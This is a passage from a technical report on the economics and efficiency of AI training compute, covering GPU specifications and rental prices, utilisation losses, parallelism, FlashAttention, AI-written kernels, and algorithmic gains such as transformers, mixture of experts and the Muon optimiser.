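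| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum power (W) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 | None | None | 2.0 | 400 | About $13,000 |
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | None | 3.35 | 700 | $26,000 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 1,000–1,400 | About $37,000 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 8 | 1,000–1,400 | About $42,000 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 19.2 | 1,800–2,300 | |

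Nvidia's product page lists speeds twice as high for the H100, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. These "sparse" ratings apply only if two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, so that the chip can skip half the work. Without sparsity, the speeds are half as high, according to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet.

Developers rarely use this sparsity feature because forcing half the numbers to zero makes models less accurate. AMD dropped it from the 8-, 6- and 4-bit formats of its MI355X chip to save space. Using the sparse rating to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B from its chip time would double the result from 4.4 × 10²⁵ to 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

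Nvidia's advertised speed for Rubin can also mislead. It is 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for "inference", five times the GB200's dense 4-bit speed. Rubin reaches that speed only if it can skip enough zeros that occur naturally in the data, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt it will. For training, the right figure is the dense speed of 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### How fast price-performance has improved

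The 49 per cent yearly improvement in chip price-performance since 2023 is an average across all chips bought, weighted by spending. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range is 36 to 66 per cent. Price-performance improved only about 6 per cent a year while the H100 dominated sales, then roughly doubled each year after the move to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

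The next table compares individual chips with an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| A100 | 0.65 |
| H100 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

Google's and Amazon's chips look much cheaper partly because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. A developer who rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, so the advantage for outside customers is smaller than it appears in the table.

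Epoch AI measures a chip's performance as its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it operates on, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise the score. By this measure the GB200 scores the same at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The GB300 scores 50 per cent higher, but only at 4 bits. A developer who trains in 8- or 16-bit numbers pays more for the GB300 and gets the same speed.

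This affects the overall trend, because more than half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025 went on the GB300. Using its 8-bit speed instead lowers average performance per dollar in that quarter by about 18 per cent. Buyers who could not use 4-bit arithmetic still gained a great deal from Blackwell, but less than the overall trend suggests.

### Energy efficiency

An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule (the energy one watt supplies in a second). Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading chips had historically doubled every two years. At that pace, efficiency would have nearly quadrupled in the four years between the H100 and Rubin.

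The old trend in energy efficiency has not held at 16 bits. Rubin at its full 2,300 watts performs about 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, a quarter more than the H100 and no more than Blackwell. At 8 bits it performs 7.6 × 10¹², about 2.7 times the H100's 8-bit figure. The old trend in 16-bit speed per chip has held up better. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* put that growth at 36 per cent a year. Rubin's fourfold gain over the H100 is slightly faster, but Rubin also draws more than three times as much power.

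Energy efficiency has little effect on the total cost of training. At 40 per cent utilisation and full power, H100s would use about 49 gigawatt-hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit numbers. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $4 million, a few per cent of the price of renting the chips. Efficiency matters more because it determines how much computing fits on a site with a fixed power supply. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days using 8-bit numbers, or 18 days using 16-bit numbers.

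### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs

For rented chips, the amount of training compute per dollar is:

**FLOP per dollar = rated FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly price**

An H100 at $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation gives 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 2, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million.

H100s rented for more than that in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of actual rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page gives $3.68 in April 2026 for the B200, a Blackwell chip rated at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, slightly below the GB200. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation throughout, which is optimistic for 8-bit training.

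| Chip and hourly price | Format | FLOP per dollar | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | 16-bit | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | $140 million |
| H100 at $2.74 | 16-bit | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | $192 million |
| H100 at $3.53 | 16-bit | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | $248 million |
| B200 at $3.68 | 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | $114 million |
| B200 at $3.68 | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | $57 million |

At the prices people paid, moving from the H100 to the B200 cuts the cost by about 40 per cent, and moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could then halve it. The rated 4-bit speed would reduce the cost to $28 million. With the 20 per cent speed-up measured for Dory instead, the cost would be about $95 million.

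Rental prices do not always fall as chips age. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for the H100 dropped from $2.65–3.30 an hour in late 2023 to $1.45–2.00 in December 2025, then rose to $2.10–2.70 by April 2026, when on-demand H100s had sold out. A developer signing a new H100 contract that April got roughly a quarter less compute per dollar than one signing in December. When chips are scarce, their owners keep part of the benefit of better hardware by charging higher rents.

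### Is a 4-bit FLOP the same unit as a 16-bit FLOP?

Totals of training compute count 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally, whereas Epoch AI's price-performance measure counts four 4-bit operations as one 16-bit operation. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100. If every operation counts equally, the GB300 at 4 bits is about 800 times as fast as the P100 at 16 bits.

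Weighting operations by their bits matches the chip time they take on a GB200, where one 16-bit operation takes as much time as two 8-bit or four 4-bit ones. It fits Rubin less well, where one 16-bit operation takes as much time as 4.4 operations at 8 bits or almost nine at 4 bits.

A plain count of operations reflects what a model learns better than a count weighted by bit length. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model with the same number of operations in both formats, and the 4-bit version was only slightly worse. If matching a 16-bit run takes 60 per cent more tokens, a 4-bit operation is worth about 0.6 of a 16-bit one, far more than the quarter that its length suggests. But the ratio varies between 4-bit formats, since the MXFP4 run needed 36 per cent more operations than Nvidia's format to reach the same loss.

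Comparisons across years therefore mix real growth with changes in number format. A developer can record more FLOP by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. This increase is small compared with the growth since GPT-3, but it matters when two recent models differ by a factor of two or three.

The estimate that 100,000 GB200s would need about three and a half months to reach Astra's total assumes their 16-bit speed. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, they would need less than two months, or could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the original time. If we don't know whether a developer used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to train a model on Rubin, our estimate of its training compute will be uncertain by more than a factor of four. Counts of chips in H100 equivalents also depend on the number format, because a Rubin GPU equals nearly nine H100s by its 8-bit speed but only four when it trains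 a model in 16-bit numbers.

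## Why do chips deliver less than their rated speed?

The start-up Reflection took 22 days to pretrain its Beam model on a cluster that could have done it in less than three days at full rated speed. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, and training it on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs and rates each at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. For most of the 22 days, these GPUs were moving data, waiting for each other or restarting after failures.

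### What utilisation counts

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) compares the work a model needs with the work its chips could do in the same time:

**MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ rated FLOP/s**

Hardware FLOP utilisation also counts operations that the chips repeat to save memory. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter image and video model trained on 256 GB200s. The training software first reported 26 per cent utilisation. Once engineers counted the repeated forward pass, the figure rose to 33 per cent, close to the 34 per cent that the chips' own counters showed. By the usual definitions, 26 per cent is the MFU and 33 per cent is the hardware utilisation.

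Monitoring software often shows another figure, "GPU utilisation", which can stay high while a chip waits for data from memory (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, 2026).

MFU also depends on which rated speed goes into the formula. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides by the 16-bit speed even when training in 4-bit numbers, so its MFU can exceed 100 per cent. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia reports 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GB200 for DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit numbers. That is 42 per cent of the chip's 16-bit speed but 21 per cent of its 8-bit speed.

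Raising MFU increases training compute without any new chips. At their full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. At 30 per cent MFU they would perform 2.3 × 10²⁵, and at 40 per cent 3.1 × 10²⁵, a third more. To get the same increase at 30 per cent, the developer would need another 3,333 GPUs.

### What developers achieve

Several large training runs between 2022 and 2024 reached 40 to 55 per cent of their chips' rated speed. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes 55.2 per cent for MegaScale, ByteDance's training system. Some recent runs do equally well. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports 56 per cent on H100s. Others do much worse, including the further training of two small Qwen3 models on Turkish legal text that *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes.

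| Run or test | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 530 billion parameters | 2022 | 2,240 A100s | 54% |
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 | H100s | 56% |
| Mecellem, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | 2026 | Up to 400 H100s | 19–21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's 16-bit test | 2026 | 256 GB200s | 34% |
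| Beam pretraining | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 18–21% |

Beam's MFU was 21 per cent in steady running but averaged 18 per cent because training was slow after each restart. In later stages with longer contexts, MFU fell to 13.7 and then 7.7 per cent. Those two figures probably understate how much computation the chips did, since Reflection doesn't count the operations used to compare tokens with each other. These comparisons made up about 2 per cent of the operations in pretraining, but their share grows with context length.

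The leading companies rarely publish their utilisation. At Beam's utilisation, 100,000 GB200s would need about seven months to reach the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, twice as long as at 40 per cent.

### Time spent on memory

No large calculation reaches the rated speed. *Deep Ignorance* cites a practical maximum of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s for matrix multiplication on an H100, which is 80 per cent of its rated speed. Chips also spend much of their time on operations limited by memory speed, such as normalising and adding lists of numbers. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication took about 70 per cent of the running time for Llama 3 405B and less than half for DeepSeek-V3. A chip that multiplies at 80 per cent of its rated speed has a utilisation of 56 per cent if it multiplies for 70 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent if it multiplies for half of the time.

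Engineers reduce this loss by rewriting kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for individual operations. They can fuse several operations into one kernel, so the chip loads the numbers once and does all the operations on them before writing anything back to memory. Fusion also means the chip has fewer kernels to start, and starting each one takes a little time.

### Splitting the work across chips

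By Nvidia's count, training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 12,900 gigabytes of memory for the parameters, their updates and the intermediate results. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so more than 160 are needed just to hold all of this. Developers combine several ways of dividing the work among the GPUs.

| Form of parallelism | What it splits | What the GPUs must send |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch of text; each copy of the model processes a different part | The parameter adjustments from each copy, for averaging once per step |
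| Tensor | The matrices inside each layer | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Pipeline | The stack of layers, cut into stages | Each stage's output to the next stage, and error signals back |
| Expert | The experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Each token to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results back |

For very long texts, developers also split the text itself across GPUs, which is called context parallelism. The GPUs must then exchange the data that attention needs to compare tokens in different parts.

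Meta divided Llama 3.1 405B eight ways by tensor and 16 ways by pipeline, so one copy of the model took 128 GPUs, and 128 copies used all 16,384. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so Meta kept it inside servers of eight GPUs. Data parallelism can use the slower network. Each GPU had to combine about 12.7 gigabytes of adjustments with those from the other copies, which takes about a quarter of a second at the network's rated 400 gigabits a second. A training step took about six seconds, and the GPUs could do much of the sending while they calculated.

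This overlap can fail for obscure reasons. In Beam's training, a normalisation kernel occupied so many of each GPU's processor blocks that the communication software had to wait for a free one. Reflection switched to a different kernel for the same calculation and cut the time per step by 10 per cent.

### Idle stages in a pipeline

At the start of a training step, the last stage of a pipeline has nothing to do until the first data has passed through all the earlier stages. To shorten the wait, the program cuts the batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the remaining loss as:

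**idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) ÷ (v × m)**

Here p is the number of GPUs in the pipeline, m is the number of micro-batches and v is the number of separate pieces of the network on each GPU. With 16 GPUs, 32 micro-batches and one piece per GPU, the idle time is 15/32, or 47 per cent, of the working time. If each GPU holds four shorter pieces from different parts of the network, the idle time falls to 12 per cent, but the GPUs send data between stages four times as often.

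The formula also helps explain why adding GPUs lowers utilisation. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, so each copy of the model processed half as much text per step. With half as many micro-batches, the idle time in the example would double to 23 per cent. Meta's MFU fell only slightly, from 43 to 41 per cent.

### Uneven work in mixture-of-experts models

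DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token. It needs enough GPUs to hold all of them, but does so little arithmetic per token that the GPUs have little to compute while data is in transit. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, sending tokens to their experts and back can take up to 60 per cent of such a model's training time without optimisation. Even after optimisation, choosing experts and sorting tokens adds about 9 per cent to the time for each layer. The experts are also small, and GPUs multiply small matrices less efficiently.

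Some experts receive more tokens than others. If one GPU receives 30 per cent more tokens than the average, the others must wait for it, and the expert calculation takes 30 per cent longer. Nvidia forced an even distribution in its tests, so the 34 per cent of rated speed it reported for DeepSeek-V3 is probably higher than a real run would achieve on the same system.

### Failures and restarts

In most large runs, all GPUs must finish a step before any can start the next, so a single slow GPU can hold up thousands of others and a broken one can stop the job. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 would have a failure about every three hours. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B was unexpectedly interrupted about that often, mostly by hardware faults. But failure rates vary a lot between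 clusters. For a job on 1,024 GPUs, the same estimate gives 49 hours between failures, while *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours.

With each failure, a training run loses the time it takes to restart and the progress since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Saving more often reduces the lost progress but also takes time. Beam's pretraining recovered from failures 103 times. The median wait for the first new step was 9.7 minutes, but training then took another 50 minutes to get back to 95 per cent of its normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had fully sped up.

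Only 77 per cent of Beam's 21.9 days went into steps that Reflection kept, partly because the cluster spent 1.7 days on other work. With an average MFU of 18 per cent, the GPUs therefore delivered about 14 per cent of their rated speed over the whole period. Better software can recover much of the lost time. After Reflection fixed several problems, the useful share of time rose to 92 per cent for the last fifth of the steps. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 97 per cent over three months for another ByteDance system, on 9,600 GPUs, despite more than 38,000 detected failures.

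Epoch AI estimates that a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes. If the whole job stopped each time and took an hour to recover, as Beam's did, it would make no progress. A run of that size would need a way to replace broken chips while the others keep working.

### How FlashAttention saves time

Attention calculates a score for each pair of tokens. It turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of numbers called values, which carry information from the other tokens. A text of 1,024 tokens has about a million scores. A batch of 64 texts, with 16 sets of scores per layer, has about a billion scores in each layer, which take up two gigabytes at 16 bits each. The standard method writes these scores to the GPU's main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, then writes the weights and reads them back to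 calculate the average.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed most of this traffic by working through the table in blocks. Each block is small enough to stay in the chip's own memory, which on an A100 is about ten times as fast as the main memory but holds only 192 kilobytes per multiprocessor. Each weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the token's scores, and this sum is unknown until the last block. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running sum and a running average, and corrects the average after every block.

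Suppose the first block has two scores with exponentials of 2 and 6, and their values are 10 and 20. The sum is 8 and the average is (2 × 10 + 6 × 20) ÷ 8 = 17.5. The next block has one score with an exponential of 8 and a value of 30. The new sum is 16, and the new average is (8 × 17.5 + 8 × 30) ÷ 16 = 23.75. Calculating all three at once gives (20 + 120 + 240) ÷ 16, which is also 23.75. The method is exact apart from rounding, and the chip never has to store the full table. (To keep the exponentials from becoming too large, the program subtracts the highest score so far from each score and rescales its totals when it finds a higher one.)

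The backward pass needs the weights again. FlashAttention recalculates them from the saved sums, because that is faster than reading them from main memory. Dao and colleagues measured both passes on an A100 for a medium-sized version of GPT-2:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

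The chip did 13 per cent more operations in less than a fifth of the time. The extra operations are recomputation, which the model's FLOP count excludes, so the count stays the same and MFU rises because the work takes less time. Training GPT-2 from start to finish was up to three times as fast as with common software of the time.

Engineers have to redo such work for each generation of chips. Blackwell's multipliers are so fast that calculating the weights and moving data within the chip can now limit the speed of attention. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presents a redesign of these steps that gained an average of 7.3 per cent over FlashAttention-4, which was already written for Blackwell.

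### The work behind a steady figure

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that keeping utilisation steady takes a great deal of engineering. Faster chips spend more of their time waiting for data, and larger clusters have more data to exchange, so utilisation would fall if nobody improved the software. A company that keeps utilisation constant while its cluster grows therefore seems to have made no progress in software, and the hardware gets all the credit.

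Nvidia's tests with DeepSeek-V3 fit this account. The GB200's rated 8-bit speed is 2.5 times the H100's, and its measured speed was 2.8 times as high, so utilisation barely changed, from 19 to 21 per cent. Nvidia achieved this by using different communication software on each system. The H100 test also used four times as many GPUs, which probably lowered its result. By contrast, utilisation was lower on Beam's GPUs than on Meta's H100s. Their rated speed was 2.3 times as high, but each did about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s in steady running, compared with 400 trillion for the H100s.

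Byrnes warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company's utilisation falls from 60 to 40 per cent when it buys more chips, then gradually returns to 60. The recovery multiplies output by 1.5, but the growth in training compute already includes it, so also counting it as an improvement in training methods would overstate total progress. Patel and Han similarly write that work such as FlashAttention mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, rather than reducing the FLOP needed to reach the same result.

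These gains are also limited, as Byrnes notes, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent. If 80 per cent is the practical limit for matrix multiplication, a run at 40 per cent can at most double its speed on the same chips and in the same number format. On the same assumption, Beam could have run nearly four times as fast.

### Kernels written by AI

AI systems now do some of this engineering. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, describes a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on code for attention for seven days without human help. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. The best ran at up to 1,668 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, about 74 per cent of the chip's rated speed. That was up to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5 per cent faster than Nvidia's own library, both of which had taken experts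 months to optimise.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that general coding agents also wrote fast B200 kernels for newer kinds of attention and for mixture-of-experts layers, using about 1.9 billion tokens. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a model trained to write kernels, which beat an automatic compiler on 100, 100 and 92 per cent of tasks on the three levels of KernelBench, a standard test.

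The speed of AI-written kernels depends heavily on the system that writes them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026), whose experiments included the small model GPT-5-mini, found that these kernels often failed to beat compiled code and that more attempts did not bring proportionate gains. Mean speed-ups can also overstate the typical gain, because a few very large gains dominate them. One system compared in *LLM4LLM* (2026) has a mean speed-up of 10.2 but a geometric mean of only 2.6.

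A faster kernel speeds up training only in proportion to the share of training time that kernel takes. Chen and colleagues tested only the forward pass of attention. If the forward pass takes 5 per cent of a training run, making it 10 per cent faster shortens the run by less than half a per cent. Agents would have to improve many kernels, and the communication between chips, to raise utilisation from 30 to 40 per cent.

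## Which changes make each FLOP go further?

Raising utilisation gets more FLOP from the same chips. Researchers can also reach the same result with fewer FLOP by changing the model's design, the optimiser or the training text. The largest measured saving came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, and it seems to grow with the size of the run. Most other changes to the network cut compute by less than half. In small models, better training text has saved more compute than better model recipes have.

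### Gains that change with scale

Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute. If an old method reaches a certain loss with C FLOP and a new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C) FLOP, the gain is f(C). A single figure, such as "three times as efficient", is the gain at one amount of compute.

The shape of the function depends on two scaling laws. If the old method's loss above the floor E falls as A × C⁻ᵃ and the new method's as B × C⁻ᵇ, setting the two losses equal gives

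**f(C) = k × C¹⁻ʳ**

where r is a/b and k is A/B raised to the power 1/b. If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's loss falls faster with compute, b is larger than a and the gain keeps growing. A test on small models then understates what the change will save in a large run. A change that does harm at small scale could even help at large scale.

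### From recurrence to attention

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers that serves as its memory. It can use a name from the start of a document later only if its memory still holds that name after hundreds of updates. In a transformer, the attention layers compare each token directly with the earlier ones, so the distance between tokens matters much less.

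Transformers can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. Parallel processing keeps chips busier, but it doesn't affect the compute-equivalent gain, which compares only FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the transformers, so r is 0.72 and the transformer's gain grows as C⁰·²⁸, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute.

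The LSTMs may have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap.

### Single changes to the transformer

Researchers have changed almost every part of the transformer since 2017. To measure how much compute these changes save, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one part at a time and recorded how much it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

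| Change | How it works | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers entering a layer at a steady size | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Marks a token's position by rotating the numbers that attention compares | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Lets some of a layer's numbers scale others up or down | 1.17 |
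| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Leaves out the step of subtracting the average | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Lower the learning rate along different curves | Under 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the separate gains implies that an early-style transformer with the old normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one. The fitted curves gave a ratio of only 1.33, but individual training runs gave 2.7, so the measurement is rough. With the switch from LSTMs included, the predicted gain is 21.7 times, whereas the actual gain was 7.9 times.

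This is probably because the parts of each design suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. This test would exaggerate how much the newer engine contributed. A developer who adds up savings from separate experiments will exaggerate the contribution of each change in the same way.

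Compute-equivalent gain understates the value of some of these changes, because they also make training more stable. If a run would break down halfway without a change, that change has no meaningful compute-equivalent gain.

### A reconstructed gain of 3,360

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. The changes in the table account for far less than that. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the difference by extending their scaling curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. Because gains multiply, they use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total.

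| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including an assumed 2 for mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total. The saving from Chinchilla proportions grows with scale because Kaplan's proportions are further from optimal in larger runs. Under the paper's formula, the saving is a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's proportions exactly, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

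The total of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest training runs used to estimate it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so the curves have to hold for runs about 65,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Earlier versions of the paper gave different totals.

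The result also depends on which network gets the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If an early transformer with the best proportions has that budget, the fitted curves give it a gain of about 1,400-fold over an LSTM, close to the paper's 352 × 3.7. If the LSTM has that budget, the same curves give the transformer a gain of only about 230-fold.

The finding that the two scale-dependent changes together account for most of the gain is more secure, since it held throughout the sensitivity tests. It implies that if developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only trained larger ones, the measured gain over LSTMs would still have risen every year. Small developers would have seen much less of that gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a total gain of only about 20-fold.

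### More parameters for the same FLOP

Mixture of experts gives a model more parameters for almost the same FLOP per token. If a developer replaces a layer of one billion parameters with eight experts of that size and sends each token to one of them, the layer has eight times as many parameters to store what it learns.

For a fixed FLOP budget, increasing sparsity (the share of parameters that a given token doesn't use) has so far kept lowering loss. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports scaling laws for sparsity from 50 to 98 per cent, and greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at each of five budgets. As sparsity rose, the best model had more parameters in total but used fewer for each token, which left compute for more training tokens.

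Estimates of the saving vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of two, based on earlier comparisons with ordinary "dense" models. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a formula to more than 300 trained models and used it to design one with 17.5 billion parameters, which needed less than a seventh of the compute of its dense equivalent. The two figures may differ because Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023, and researchers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts. A single factor for "mixture of experts" therefore means little unless the sparsity and date are also given.

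Developers can also combine mixture of experts with looping, which passes tokens through the same layers several times. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), going from one expert to eight lowered the predicted loss at both 5 × 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. Each extra loop acted like additional parameters, but the gains diminished toward a limit, which was higher for models with more experts. Looping uses extra FLOP, so it mainly helps developers who have spare compute but want to keep the model small.

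Mixture of experts reduces chip time by less than it reduces FLOP, because these models tend to run at lower utilisation than dense ones. If a model needs a seventh of a dense model's FLOP but runs at half the utilisation, it takes two sevenths of the chip time, so chip time falls by a factor of 3.5 rather than seven.

### Cheaper attention

Sliding-window attention compares each token only with the few thousand tokens before it instead of the whole context. Developers usually keep full attention in some layers so that information from further back can still reach later tokens.

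The saving grows with the length of the context. At 131,072 tokens, the comparisons in Llama 3.1 405B take about 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, and the rest of the model takes 2.4 × 10¹². If three quarters of the layers compared each token with only the previous 4,096, the comparisons would fall to about 0.9 × 10¹² and the total by about 41 per cent. At 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the training, removing every comparison would save only about 8 per cent. These figures are upper limits on the gain, because a model that uses less of the context may learn less from each token.

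Other variants reduce memory use instead of arithmetic. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3.1 uses, several sets of attention scores share the same stored numbers for each earlier token. This barely changes the FLOP count, but the model needs much less memory to run on long contexts.

### AdamW and Muon

The optimiser is the rule that turns the results of the backward pass into changes to the parameters. AdamW, the standard choice for years, treats each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss) and of the gradient's square. It then divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter with small but consistent gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

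Muon treats the gradients for a whole matrix together. Mathematically, a matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with its own strength, called a singular value. If a few patterns are much stronger than the rest, an ordinary update changes the matrix almost only along those few. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so the weaker patterns also contribute. Calculating the patterns exactly would take too long, as Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, explains. Muon instead scales the matrix down and then applies the same short calculation five times, which changes each strength s as follows:

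**s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵**

Strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 all become about 0.7. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and it added less than 2 per cent to the running time in Jordan's tests. AdamW still updates the embedding table, the output layer and parameters that do not form a matrix, according to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025).

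Muon also takes less memory than AdamW because it does not store a running average of squared gradients. However, it needs each matrix in one piece, which makes the work harder to split across GPUs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) discusses this trade-off.

A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues found that Muon needed half the compute of AdamW. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites this result and notes that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon. But a new optimiser can easily look better than it is, because its inventors tend to tune it more carefully than the old one. For example, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3 made a model with 100 million parameters train twice as fast with AdamW.

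In a comparison of 11 optimisers tuned with equal care, Muon and SOAP, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models with about 100 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as efficient. If that decline continued, Muon would save almost no compute in a frontier model.

The decline may come from poor tuning, since trying many settings on a large model takes too much compute. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change with a model's width and depth. With those rules, Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

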